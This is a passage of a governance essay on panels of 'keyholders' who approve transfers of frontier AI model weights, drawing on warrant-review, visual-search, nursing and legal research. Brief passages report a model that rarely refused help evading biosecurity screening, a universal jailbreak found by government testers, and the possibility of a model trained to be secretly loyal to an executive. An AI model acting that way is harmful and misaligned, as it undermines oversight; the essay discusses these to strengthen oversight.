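Refusals took longer, with a median of almost seven minutes. In principle they could be quicker, since a judge can stop reading on noticing that an essential element is missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal. A keyholder with the same habit would catch a careless request but would probably approve a well-written false one within minutes.

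The judges also differed greatly. Most had a median review time of two to four minutes, but a few took about one minute, and in one district the slowest took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Some approved nearly everything, while others approved less than 80%. Officers told the researchers that they often held an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. A requester who needs approval from any three of five keyholders wouldn't have to wait, because they could send the file to the three who read least.

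Legal training seems to have made judges less likely to approve applications. The odds of approval were about 0.4 times as high for a judge with a law degree as for one without. Former prosecutors also approved less often than other judges, perhaps because they knew how such applications go wrong. This is weak evidence, since only eight of the judges lacked a law degree and the researchers could not show that training caused the difference. Still, it is a reason to want a keyholder who has run a model-serving cluster and written access requests.

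### Whether the applications were simply good

Fast reviews and high approval rates can have an innocent explanation. Officers learn what judges want and have little reason to submit hopeless applications, while experienced judges know which paragraphs matter. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested this by removing the applications that should have been quickest to review.

| Approved applications included | Median review time |
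|---|---|
| All | 2 min 50 s |
| Without drunk-driving cases, which are mostly routine | 3 min 11 s |
| Without close copies of other applications | about 2 min 40 s |
| First submissions only | 2 min 53 s |

None of these exclusions changed the median by much. The researchers also considered whether judges were skipping standard wording, such as the officer's qualifications, so they used a language model to pick out the factual part of each application, which had a median length of 465 words out of 979. The length of that part was barely correlated with review time (0.066, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo takes the weak link between length and time as a sign of "perfunctory reading".

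That correlation may exaggerate the problem, because a few very long reviews can distort it, and one application stayed open for 43 hours before approval. When the researchers controlled for other factors, each additional 600 words added about a minute. Judges therefore spent more time on longer documents, but at a pace closer to skimming than to ordinary reading, which averages 238 words a minute. At the ordinary pace, a judge could read 465 words of facts in two minutes and have almost a minute left, so the innocent explanation is plausible for a typical application.

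It is much less plausible for some of the fastest approvals. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time no-knock raid. The detailed justification ran to nearly 2,700 words, which would take an average adult about fifteen times as long to read. Another judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant that named no owner and, taken literally, allowed police to seize anyone's rose gold iPhone if it had a clear case and a broken screen protector.

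The researchers also read 231 approved applications chosen at random. They expected most to be justified and found several with very weak grounds. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what it would show. But nobody knows how many of the 33,465 applications deserved refusal, so the researchers cannot calculate an error rate. They conclude that the judges were not pure rubber stamps and probably stopped the worst applications, but that reviews this short will miss subtler faults.

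Keyholders could do better than these judges because they would have fewer files and, ideally, fewer other duties. A Utah judge on warrant duty also handles arrest warrants, bail decisions and protective orders. But the judges had a familiar form and one legal standard to apply, and a defendant could challenge a bad warrant later. A request to move model weights may involve a new customer, a new kind of hardware and a new model all at once.

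### Oracle and TikTok's source code

Even a large company with many experts can lack the time for a full inspection. In 2022 TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered the US government a security agreement under which the American software company Oracle would inspect its source code. The government rejected the offer. In 2024 the Justice Department told a federal appeals court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years.

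That works out to about 1.8 million lines a day, including weekends, so software would have had to do nearly all of the reading. TikTok's engineers would also have kept changing the code while Oracle inspected it. The government had reason to stress the difficulty, because it was defending a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. TikTok maintained that its plan was workable. The court upheld the law.

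Keyholders have a narrower job than Oracle would have had, because they judge one transfer at a time. But they would face a similar problem if they tried to inspect all the software on a destination cluster or find out overnight what a new model can do. It would help if an outside evaluator tested the model in advance, and specialists could do the same for the serving software. Keyholders would then only need to ask what has changed since those tests.

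### Whether AI can supply the expertise

An AI model can read a long request file in seconds and explain its technical terms to a lawyer. It is less certain whether it can also judge the request. The closest evidence is from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Ten researchers scored proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and had scored one proposal clearly higher. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. The margin of error was about ten percentage points for each model, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.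 The other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Before discussion, their preferences matched only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% on the judgments they felt strongly about, but 49% across all judgments. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because one person had misread the text, which discussion can fix, while others were about whether a technique would work. A panel of keyholders should also expect honest experts to disagree on some requests, however long they talk.

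The researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and another four for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise the researchers' agreement. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest setting, but did not reliably help the other models.

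One of the models' mistakes was to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it came with, even though their instructions told them not to. This tendency would be dangerous in a keyholder's adviser, because a careful liar would make the details of a request fit its stated purpose, and the model might approve it for that reason.

The instructions given to an AI adviser also matter. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise weak research ideas. Under standard instructions, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B caught only 5% of the weak proposals. Under stricter instructions it caught 56%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Newer models may do better, but whoever writes the adviser's instructions will still influence how often it objects.

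Research taste is unusually hard to judge. Many of the questions a keyholder faces have more definite answers, such as whether a contract provides for a full copy or whether a request differs from the last ten. Models should be far more useful for these questions, as long as a person checks the passages they cite.

The most convenient adviser would be the developer's own model, since it is probably among the best available and the company could let it read secret files. But the developer trains and runs that model, so a chief executive who wanted a request to pass could have someone change its instructions, read the keyholders' questions or switch it off. The chief executive might also have had the model trained to be secretly loyal to them.

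A rival developer's model would avoid most of this, but the keyholders would have to send confidential files to a competitor. The rival model's mistakes might also overlap with those of the developer's model. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' choices of what to research next with those of the papers' authors. Different models seemed to share some preferences that the authors did not. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

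The keyholders could instead run an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. It might be weaker than the developer's best model, but the developer could not alter it or see what the keyholders asked it. This seems the best choice for reading files and finding gaps, though they would need someone to maintain it.

### An illustrative time budget

Suppose a panel of five keyholders receives 1,000 requests a year, about four each working day. Three keyholders review each request, and the five share the work equally, so each reads 600 files a year. A full-time keyholder has 1,600 hours a year for reviewing. These numbers are assumptions to show the scale, since no developer has published a count of such requests.

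| Time each reviewer spends on a request | Hours per keyholder per year | Full-time jobs for the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, the Utah median | 30 | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 0.9 |
| 4 hours | 2,400 | 7.5 |
| 2 working days (16 hours) | 9,600 | 30 |

Outside experts with other jobs could manage three minutes per request, but that is barely enough to read a short file. Half an hour per request would take each of them about six hours a week, which is realistic if the company pays them, and would let them read carefully and perhaps make one phone call. Four hours per request would let them examine the contract and talk to the customer, but five people working full-time could not keep up. If all five keyholders read every request, so that nobody could choose the three most lenient, the panel's total hours would rise by two-thirds.

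The workload becomes manageable if few requests need serious work. If 20 of the 1,000 requests took two days each and the rest took three minutes, each keyholder would spend about 220 hours a year, or half a day a week. Someone would have to identify the 20 that need the longer review, and anyone making a dangerous request would have an incentive to make it look routine.

A minimum reading time would be a poor substitute for a sensible workload. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that a timer would make police officers wait longer without necessarily making judges read more. They prefer occasional random audits by other judges. Such audits would also suit keyholders, because an auditor can ask what the reviewer noticed.

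### Emergencies and deadlines

Working time is only part of the delay. A keyholder might need four hours of work to check the Friday request but have to wait until Monday for the right official to answer the phone. Adding keyholders or AI advisers would not shorten that wait.

Deadlines also affect how well people judge. A study led by de Figueiredo found that American federal judges decided faster and appeared to make more mistakes as a reporting deadline approached. A later study by Jonathan Petkun also found that they sped up, but it found only mixed evidence that they made more mistakes.

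In AI, developers often set the timetable for outside reviewers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biosecurity review of an OpenAI model that began on 26 October. The testers found that an early version, running without its separate classifiers, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The testers received the launch candidates on 6 November and delivered their final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The review led to a useful correction despite its speed, but the testers already had the skills, the tests and access to the model.

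A review can also fail to cover the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration. If a requester changes the model, the destination or the safeguards, keyholders should restart their review or at least take the time to check the change.

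A deadline is real if missing it will cause harm and the requester cannot postpone it. A fire in a data centre creates such a deadline, as would an attack that forces a company to move its weights before intruders reach them. Keyholders can prepare for these emergencies by agreeing on backup sites and keeping someone on call who understands the systems. They then only have to confirm that the emergency is happening and that the request stays within the plan.

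In the Friday case, the keyholders should ask who chose the morning deadline and what the customer would lose if the copy arrived on Monday. If the agency set the deadline, an official should be able to explain why. If the chief executive set it, the company can extend it, and refusing to would be a reason for suspicion. The rules should also keep a request blocked while keyholders wait for an answer. Otherwise, a requester could get it through by submitting the file late.

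## Error rates when almost every request is legitimate

A keyholder on a busy panel may read hundreds of requests a year, nearly all of them legitimate. Approving a request seems to do no harm, but refusing one brings a complaint that is usually justified. Under these conditions, a person appointed to judge can drift into approving everything without deciding to. Psychologists have measured a similar drift in people who search for things that are rarely there.

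### Searching for rare things

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's team thought that people who keep answering "nothing there" give up each search a little sooner.

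Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds in 1,400 pictures. Ten of them missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when one in fifty did. The other ten, who had a key that reversed their last answer, missed 4% and 10%. Most of the extra misses were therefore slips that people noticed just after answering. This is encouraging for keyholders, who can usually change their minds before the weights move.

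Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the normal work of a hospital screening service, where cancer is rare, over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Rarity was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew that the session was a study, but people would presumably try harder when they believed the patients were real.

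Checking identity cards is closer to a keyholder's work. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) asked 78 people, including 24 with professional experience of checking IDs, whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. People with and without that experience accepted a larger share of the fakes when one card in ten was fake than when half were. In earlier studies of this task, extra time and warnings had not solved the problem. People seem to lower their standards when fakes are rare, and attribute a mismatch to age or a haircut. A keyholder might similarly explain away an unfamiliar server cluster.

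Illegitimate requests for weights may be much rarer than one in ten. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### When rarity makes people stricter

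Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had volunteers act as members of an ethics board and decide whether each of 240 proposed studies should go ahead. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some volunteers, who then began to reject more borderline proposals. A keyholder who has not seen a bad request for months might similarly start to find fault with ordinary ones.

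Feedback may explain the difference. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 106 people who learned after each answer whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rare. Another 98 people, who got no feedback, did not reliably miss more but raised more false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews other experiments with similar results, including one in which experts identified blood cells.

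Keyholders get lopsided feedback. A company will quickly explain why a refusal was wrong, but someone who has obtained the weights by lying will not report the mistake. This probably pushes keyholders towards approval, although Cox compared only full feedback with none and so did not test lopsided feedback.

The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to keyholders. Most of the volunteers made hundreds of decisions lasting a few seconds each, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and stated the result in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. A keyholder who reads two or three files a day has less reason to lose concentration. The lowering of standards is more worrying, because it also happened when people had time to think. Levari's ethics reviewers did the work most like a keyholder's,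 but none of the proposals they reviewed was written to deceive them.

### Approving what AI agents do

Users of AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer, also give consent repeatedly. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has traditionally asked for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

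Most of those commands were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful.

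People make mistakes when they hurry, as well as when threats are rare. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) draws on 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied commands under time pressure. Players missed a third of the threats, even though threats made up about a third of the commands and the players knew it was a test.

Claude Code users behave differently when asked to approve plans, rejecting 39% of them. A plan is a better comparison than a command for a request to move weights, because it takes longer to read and determines more of what follows. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not measure how well they would spot a dangerous plan.

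*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their records and 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. They may have had good reason to approve more if the AI's code had improved, which the study could not measure. But the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects did not rise. Although the increase for AI-written changes was modest, it is better evidence about keyholders than the permission prompts are, because people who review finished code also have time to think.

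Reviewers who are careful with one part of the job may be careless with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A keyholder could likewise study the contract but skip the page about who will administer the cluster.

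### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain high-risk drugs before the first nurse gives them, which amounts to a 2-of-2 threshold. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review had not established whether nurses checked independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* contrasts independent checks with "primed" ones, in which the second nurse confirms the first nurse's answer instead of working it out themselves.

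Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, the median participant performed one of the seven items on the double-check list. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the record.

Other evidence is mixed. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists* cites an American trial that linked double-checked doses to a lower risk of error. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units and found that those with no second check during drug preparation were not significantly more likely to report frequent errors than those that double-checked every drug. But the units reported their own errors, and units that check more may also find more errors.

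A nurse double-checking a dose is looking for a colleague's honest mistake, and the correct dose is usually written down. Keyholders may have to detect a lie, which is harder. Like the nurse, they risk being primed to agree if they can see that two respected colleagues have already consented, so each keyholder should record a provisional decision before seeing anyone else's.

### An illustrative model

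Suppose five keyholders all read the same 1,000 requests a year, of which one is illegitimate. Each has a 0.6 probability of refusing the illegitimate request and a 0.02 probability of refusing any given legitimate one. They are honest and make mistakes independently. These numbers are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for keyholders.

If three must consent, three refusals block a request. The probability that at least three of the five refuse the illegitimate one is:

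10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

Replacing 0.6 with 0.02 and 0.4 with 0.98 gives a probability of about 0.00008 that the keyholders block a given legitimate request. With 999 legitimate requests a year, they would block about 0.08 a year, or one every 13 years.

If all five keyholders must consent, a single refusal blocks a request. They block the illegitimate request with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, and each legitimate request with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, which comes to about 96 legitimate requests blocked a year. The table also covers a threshold of four and the case where each keyholder's chance of spotting the illegitimate request falls to 0.3.

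| Who must consent | Bad request blocked (detection 0.6) | Bad request blocked (detection 0.3) | Good requests blocked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | 68% | 16% | 0.08 |
| Any 4 of 5 | 91% | 47% | 4 |
| All 5 | 99% | 83% | 96 |
| A single keyholder | 60% | 30% | 20 |

A threshold of four looks like the best compromise here. Requiring all five keyholders to approve would stop almost two legitimate requests a week, and a company would soon either press the keyholders to refuse less often or look for a way around them.

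The 3-of-5 rule's performance drops most when keyholders become less alert. When each keyholder's detection rate halves, the panel's falls by about three-quarters. At an individual detection rate of 0.3, five keyholders do worse than one would alone, because three of them must notice a problem to block a request, and most of them miss it.

Assuming that the keyholders err independently is optimistic, because all five might read the same file, written by the requester. If the lie is obvious to everyone in 60% of bad requests and invisible to everyone in the other 40%, the panel catches 60% of bad requests whatever the threshold, the same as a single keyholder would.

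Real panels would fall somewhere between these extremes. Wolfe et al. (2024) found that people's errors in a letter-search task were mostly random, so a second reader could catch many of them. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed hard-to-see targets more consistently. A careful liar tries to make the problem with a request hard to see, so keyholders would probably miss the same lies as their colleagues.

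In the model, procedural keyholders have a detection rate of zero for bad requests whose paperwork is in order, so they block none of these requests at any threshold.

### What an approval rate can show

In this model, a perfect keyholder would approve 999 of the 1,000 requests, and a rubber stamp would approve all of them. A keyholder who judged as the model assumes would approve about 979. Someone who never opened a file and refused 20 requests at random would approve 980. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the approval rate about how well any of them judged. The same caution applies to the near-total approval rates of the surveillance court and the Utah judges.

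A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because keyholders may have become careless or requesters may have learned to submit better files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly suggests that repeated approval of AI agents may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

The model also shows why most refusals will be mistakes. A keyholder who refuses about 20 good requests a year, and has a 60% chance of refusing the year's one bad request, is right in roughly one of every 34 refusals. A keyholder who noticed this pattern might reasonably stop trusting their own doubts.

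A better response is to check doubtful requests by phone, since stopping one theft of a frontier model is well worth thirty-four calls.

### Planted test requests

If only one bad request arrives each year, a company would need many years to find out whether a keyholder catches 60% of them or 30%. It can find out sooner by planting fake bad requests. With 20 a year, the better keyholder would catch about 12 and the worse one about six. The better keyholder would have less than a 1% chance of catching six or fewer.

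Airports already run such tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the scan of a real bag and tells the screener immediately if they spot it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard have to retrain.

Tests may also make keyholders more alert. Adding twenty tests would raise the share of bad requests from 0.1% to about 2%. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit without increasing false alarms by scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary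 trials.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Keyholders who see only tests with fake contract numbers will get better at spotting those, but perhaps no better at noticing that a real contract doesn't require a full copy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Tests are therefore more reliable for measuring keyholders' performance than for improving it.

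Planting a test request is harder than planting an image of a gun, because a keyholder who does the job properly will phone the customer, and someone there has to know about the test. An outside custodian should run the tests and make sure that consenting to a test request releases nothing. The custodian should also record each test in a sealed log beforehand, so that a chief executive whose real request failed can't claim it was a test.

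Some tests should appear to come from the chief executive, because a keyholder who readily refuses an unknown engineer may hesitate to refuse the person in charge. These tests can show whether the keyholder notices a false purpose, but they may not show whether the keyholder would refuse a real request, because a keyholder who suspects a drill risks nothing by refusing.

### Written reasons, rotation and independent sources

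Keyholders could also write a sentence or two explaining each consent and naming something they checked outside the file. The argument for this is mostly common sense. A person who has to name a source is more likely to consult one, and an auditor can see when the same reason appears under 50 different requests. A reason such as "All documents present" would show that a keyholder appointed to exercise judgment had only checked procedure. At 1,000 requests a year, spending five minutes writing each reason would take more than 80 hours, so it makes sense to require reasons only for unusual requests and a random sample of routine ones.

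Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but they did not test either idea. Rotation might bring in people who are not yet used to approving, but it would also remove people who remember earlier requests and could recognise a plan spread over several months. Staggering reviewers' terms would reduce that loss.

In the model, having keyholders check independent sources would help most. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 0.3 chance of exposing a lie and checks a different source. One calls the customer, another the data centre's operator, and a third the staff who approved the cluster. If they share their findings, and one solid discovery is enough to convince the others, the panel blocks the bad request 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) under a 3-of-5 rule. If they voted without sharing their findings, they would block it only 16% of the time.

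Sharing findings can also reduce wrongful refusals, because one keyholder's source may resolve another's doubt. But sharing works only if the others can verify what a keyholder found, such as a written statement from the agency that it has no such contract. A bad feeling about the request would probably not persuade them. The keyholders also need separate sources, since five who all phone the same official are relying on one person's honesty.

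## Legal duties, liability and protection

A keyholder who finds something wrong with a request may worry about being sued when deciding whether to refuse it. Keyholders who follow the rules can usually consent safely, but they can be sued for refusing even when the refusal is right.

### Ministerial and discretionary acts

When an official's duty is ministerial, as with certifying an election, a judge can issue a writ of mandamus ordering the official to perform it. When the law gives the official a choice, the act is discretionary. A court can then usually order the official to make a decision but not which decision to make, though it can intervene if the official took a bribe or relied on forbidden grounds. Officials are often immune from damages for discretionary choices, but much less often for mistakes in ministerial tasks.

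Mandamus applies mainly to public bodies, so a court could use it against a government agency that held a key. A private keyholder's duties come from a contract, but the wording matters in a similar way. If the contract requires consent whenever six items are in order, a judge can order the keyholder to consent. If it lets the keyholder refuse after considering the purpose of the request, a judge will mostly ask whether the refusal was honest and rational.

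*Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a British case, shows how that review can work. A ship's engineer had disappeared at sea, and his contract let BP withhold death benefits if, in its opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. BP concluded that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for his widow, three to two, because BP had lacked strong enough evidence for such an improbable conclusion. The judges reviewed how BP had reached its opinion and did not decide for themselves how he died. A keyholder with this kind of discretion needs a record of what they checked, because it would be a weak defence to say only that they had a bad feeling.

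If a contract mentions consent but sets no standard for giving it, the company can argue that the keyholder's job was ministerial if the keyholder refuses. The contract therefore has to state which role the keyholder has.

### Why consent is the safer choice

A company would have a weak case against a keyholder for approving what its own chief executive requested. Third parties harmed by a misused copy of the weights might sue, but they have no contract with the keyholder and would struggle to show that the keyholder owed them a duty. The main exception is a keyholder who knowingly helped with the wrongdoing.

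If a keyholder refuses, the company can claim breach of contract and the customer can claim that the keyholder interfered with its deal. Their losses are also easier to prove, because a late delivery has a date and a price.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, nobody suffers a loss until the third keyholder refuses, and a court might then hold all three responsible. A keyholder who would readily refuse when it causes no loss may therefore hesitate to be the third.

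If one wrongful block in 50 led to a lawsuit that cost $300,000 to defend, the five keyholders in the earlier model would face an expected legal bill of about $480 a year at a threshold of three, $24,000 at four and $576,000 at five. The lawsuit rate and defense cost are invented, but in this model the thresholds that catch the most bad requests also expose keyholders to the most claims. Even at a threshold of three, a single lawsuit could ruin an individual keyholder.

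### Escrow agents and directed trustees

An escrow agent holds property for two parties, such as the buyer and seller of a house, and releases it when the conditions in their instructions are met. An agent who releases it early, or refuses to release it when the conditions are met, can be liable for the loss. California courts have held that escrow agents have no general duty to police the deals they handle. Arizona's Supreme Court went further in *Burkons v. Ticor Title* (1991), requiring an agent to disclose facts that a reasonable agent would see as evidence of fraud against a party to the escrow.

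If the parties to an escrow make conflicting demands, the agent can ask a court to decide who gets the property. That would also help a keyholder when a dismissed chief executive and the board both demand the weights. But the buyer and seller in an escrow watch each other, whereas a company that moves its own weights may be the only party giving instructions.

A directed trustee has slightly more room to refuse. In a directed trust, the trustee holds the assets while another party, the trust director, controls certain decisions, such as how to invest them. A number of American states have adopted a model law for these trusts, the Uniform Directed Trust Act. Under the Washington State Legislature's version, *RCW 11.98B.080 Directed trustee*, the trustee must take reasonable action to comply with the director's instructions and is not liable for doing so. The trustee must refuse only to the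 extent that complying would be its own "willful misconduct."

The model law does not define that phrase. Delaware's own statute, as quoted by the Colorado Bar Association (2018), limits "wrongdoing" to malicious conduct or conduct designed to defraud or "seek an unconscionable advantage". A trustee who merely suspects that an instruction is unwise or improper would normally have to follow it.

Trustees can have such a light duty because beneficiaries can sue the director for a bad decision. According to commentary printed by the Maine Legislature, a director has the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. Some states reduce the trustee's liability further. A table from ACTEC (2019), an association of trust and estate lawyers, lists Idaho as imposing no liability at all on the trustee, while the District of Columbia leaves trustees liable for deciding when to follow directions. Flubacher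 (2018) notes in *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em* that the stronger statutes also relieve trustees of any duty to monitor the director or warn the beneficiaries.

An older rule required trustees to judge each instruction and refuse any that violated the trust's terms or the director's own duties. Flubacher found that by 2018 only Iowa still followed this rule outright, though Virginia used it unless a trust opted for the weaker duty. Legislatures have been moving trustees towards the procedural role.

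A chief executive's legal duties would be a poor model for a keyholder's. A chief executive owes duties to the company and its shareholders, who might profit from a dangerous transfer of the weights. The people the transfer would endanger are not owed these duties and usually could not sue over a breach.

Utah's version of the act, reproduced by Justia, has a provision worth copying that lets a trustee with "reasonable doubt" about their duty ask a court for instructions. A keyholder agreement could give keyholders the same right and require the weights to stay where they are until the court answers. This would seldom settle an urgent request overnight, because the court might need days and a classified contract would make the hearing harder to arrange.

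### What the agreement should guarantee

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose corporate law supplies some of what a judging keyholder needs.

| Protection | What Delaware law offers | What the keyholder's agreement should add |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse in good faith | Directors have wide discretion over company business, but outside contractors have only what their contract gives them | Grounds for refusal, with the company having to prove bad faith |
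| Limit on damages | A charter can excuse directors and some officers from paying for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith | A similar limit for outside keyholders |
| Indemnity (repayment of losses and legal costs) | The company may indemnify directors, officers, employees and agents who acted in good faith | A binding promise that covers outsiders |
| Paid counsel | The company may advance legal fees | A lawyer the keyholder chooses, paid from money the company does not control |
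| Stated beneficiary | Directors' duties normally run to the company and its shareholders | A duty to protect the public, and someone able to enforce it |

A promise to pay a keyholder's legal fees offers little protection if leadership can withdraw it during a dispute. In *Schoon v. Troy Corporation* (2008), a Delaware court let a board remove former directors' right to advance payment of their legal fees, even though one of them had served while the right existed. Delaware changed its law the next year, and a company now generally cannot amend its charter or bylaws to remove such a right after the conduct at issue, unless the original provision allowed it. A company can still delay payment and make the keyholder sue for it, so an independent trustee should hold the money.

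Keyholders have another gap in their protection when the company itself sues them, which is quite likely after a refusal. Delaware law lets a company cover a person's legal expenses in such a case, but not the damages they owe to the company. Directors' liability insurance also often excludes claims by the company. The company should therefore promise in the agreement not to sue over a good-faith refusal.

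That promise would not bind the customer, so customer contracts should make delivery of the weights conditional on the keyholders' consent. A refusal would then not breach the contract. This condition would prevent much of the loss that people might otherwise sue over.

Naming a beneficiary is harder under ordinary corporate law. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. A charitable trust might work better, because a state attorney general can enforce it on behalf of the public. The trust could appoint and pay the keyholders, and its terms could require them to refuse transfers that endanger the public even if the company would profit.

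A voluntary policy cannot replace any of these arrangements. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it lets outside reviewers publish their concerns if they don't reveal confidential information. But the promise to staff doesn't cover refusals to release weights, and the board can amend the policy.

### Whistleblower laws

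Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing. A keyholder needs protection for refusing to take part in it, which fewer of these laws provide. They also differ on whether they cover a keyholder from outside the organization.

| Law | Covers an outside keyholder? | Protects refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Generally no | Yes, if taking part would break the law |
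| New York's section 740 | Possibly, for an individual contractor | Yes, on a reasonable belief |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, for a contractor the company pays | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, if they learned of the breach through work | Not expressly |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees". Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include some thefts of model weights, so an employee who holds a key probably qualifies, but an outside keyholder does not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

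The employee may report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon. A chief executive's plan to spy on political opponents would usually fall outside this definition. The definition also excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government", which is a problem for a keyholder who has doubts about a government contract.

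Employees can also report violations of the act itself, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. If a developer put its keyholder rule in the framework, a covered employee could report a bypass of that rule without having to show a catastrophic risk.

Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong case. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A keyholder covered by the act should therefore put their concerns in writing when they refuse, because the law would protect the report but not the refusal.

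California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation" of the law (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). An employee who reports something needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it was unlawful. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that the refusal clause requires an actual violation, so an employee who refuses because they mistakenly believe an activity is illegal is probably not covered.

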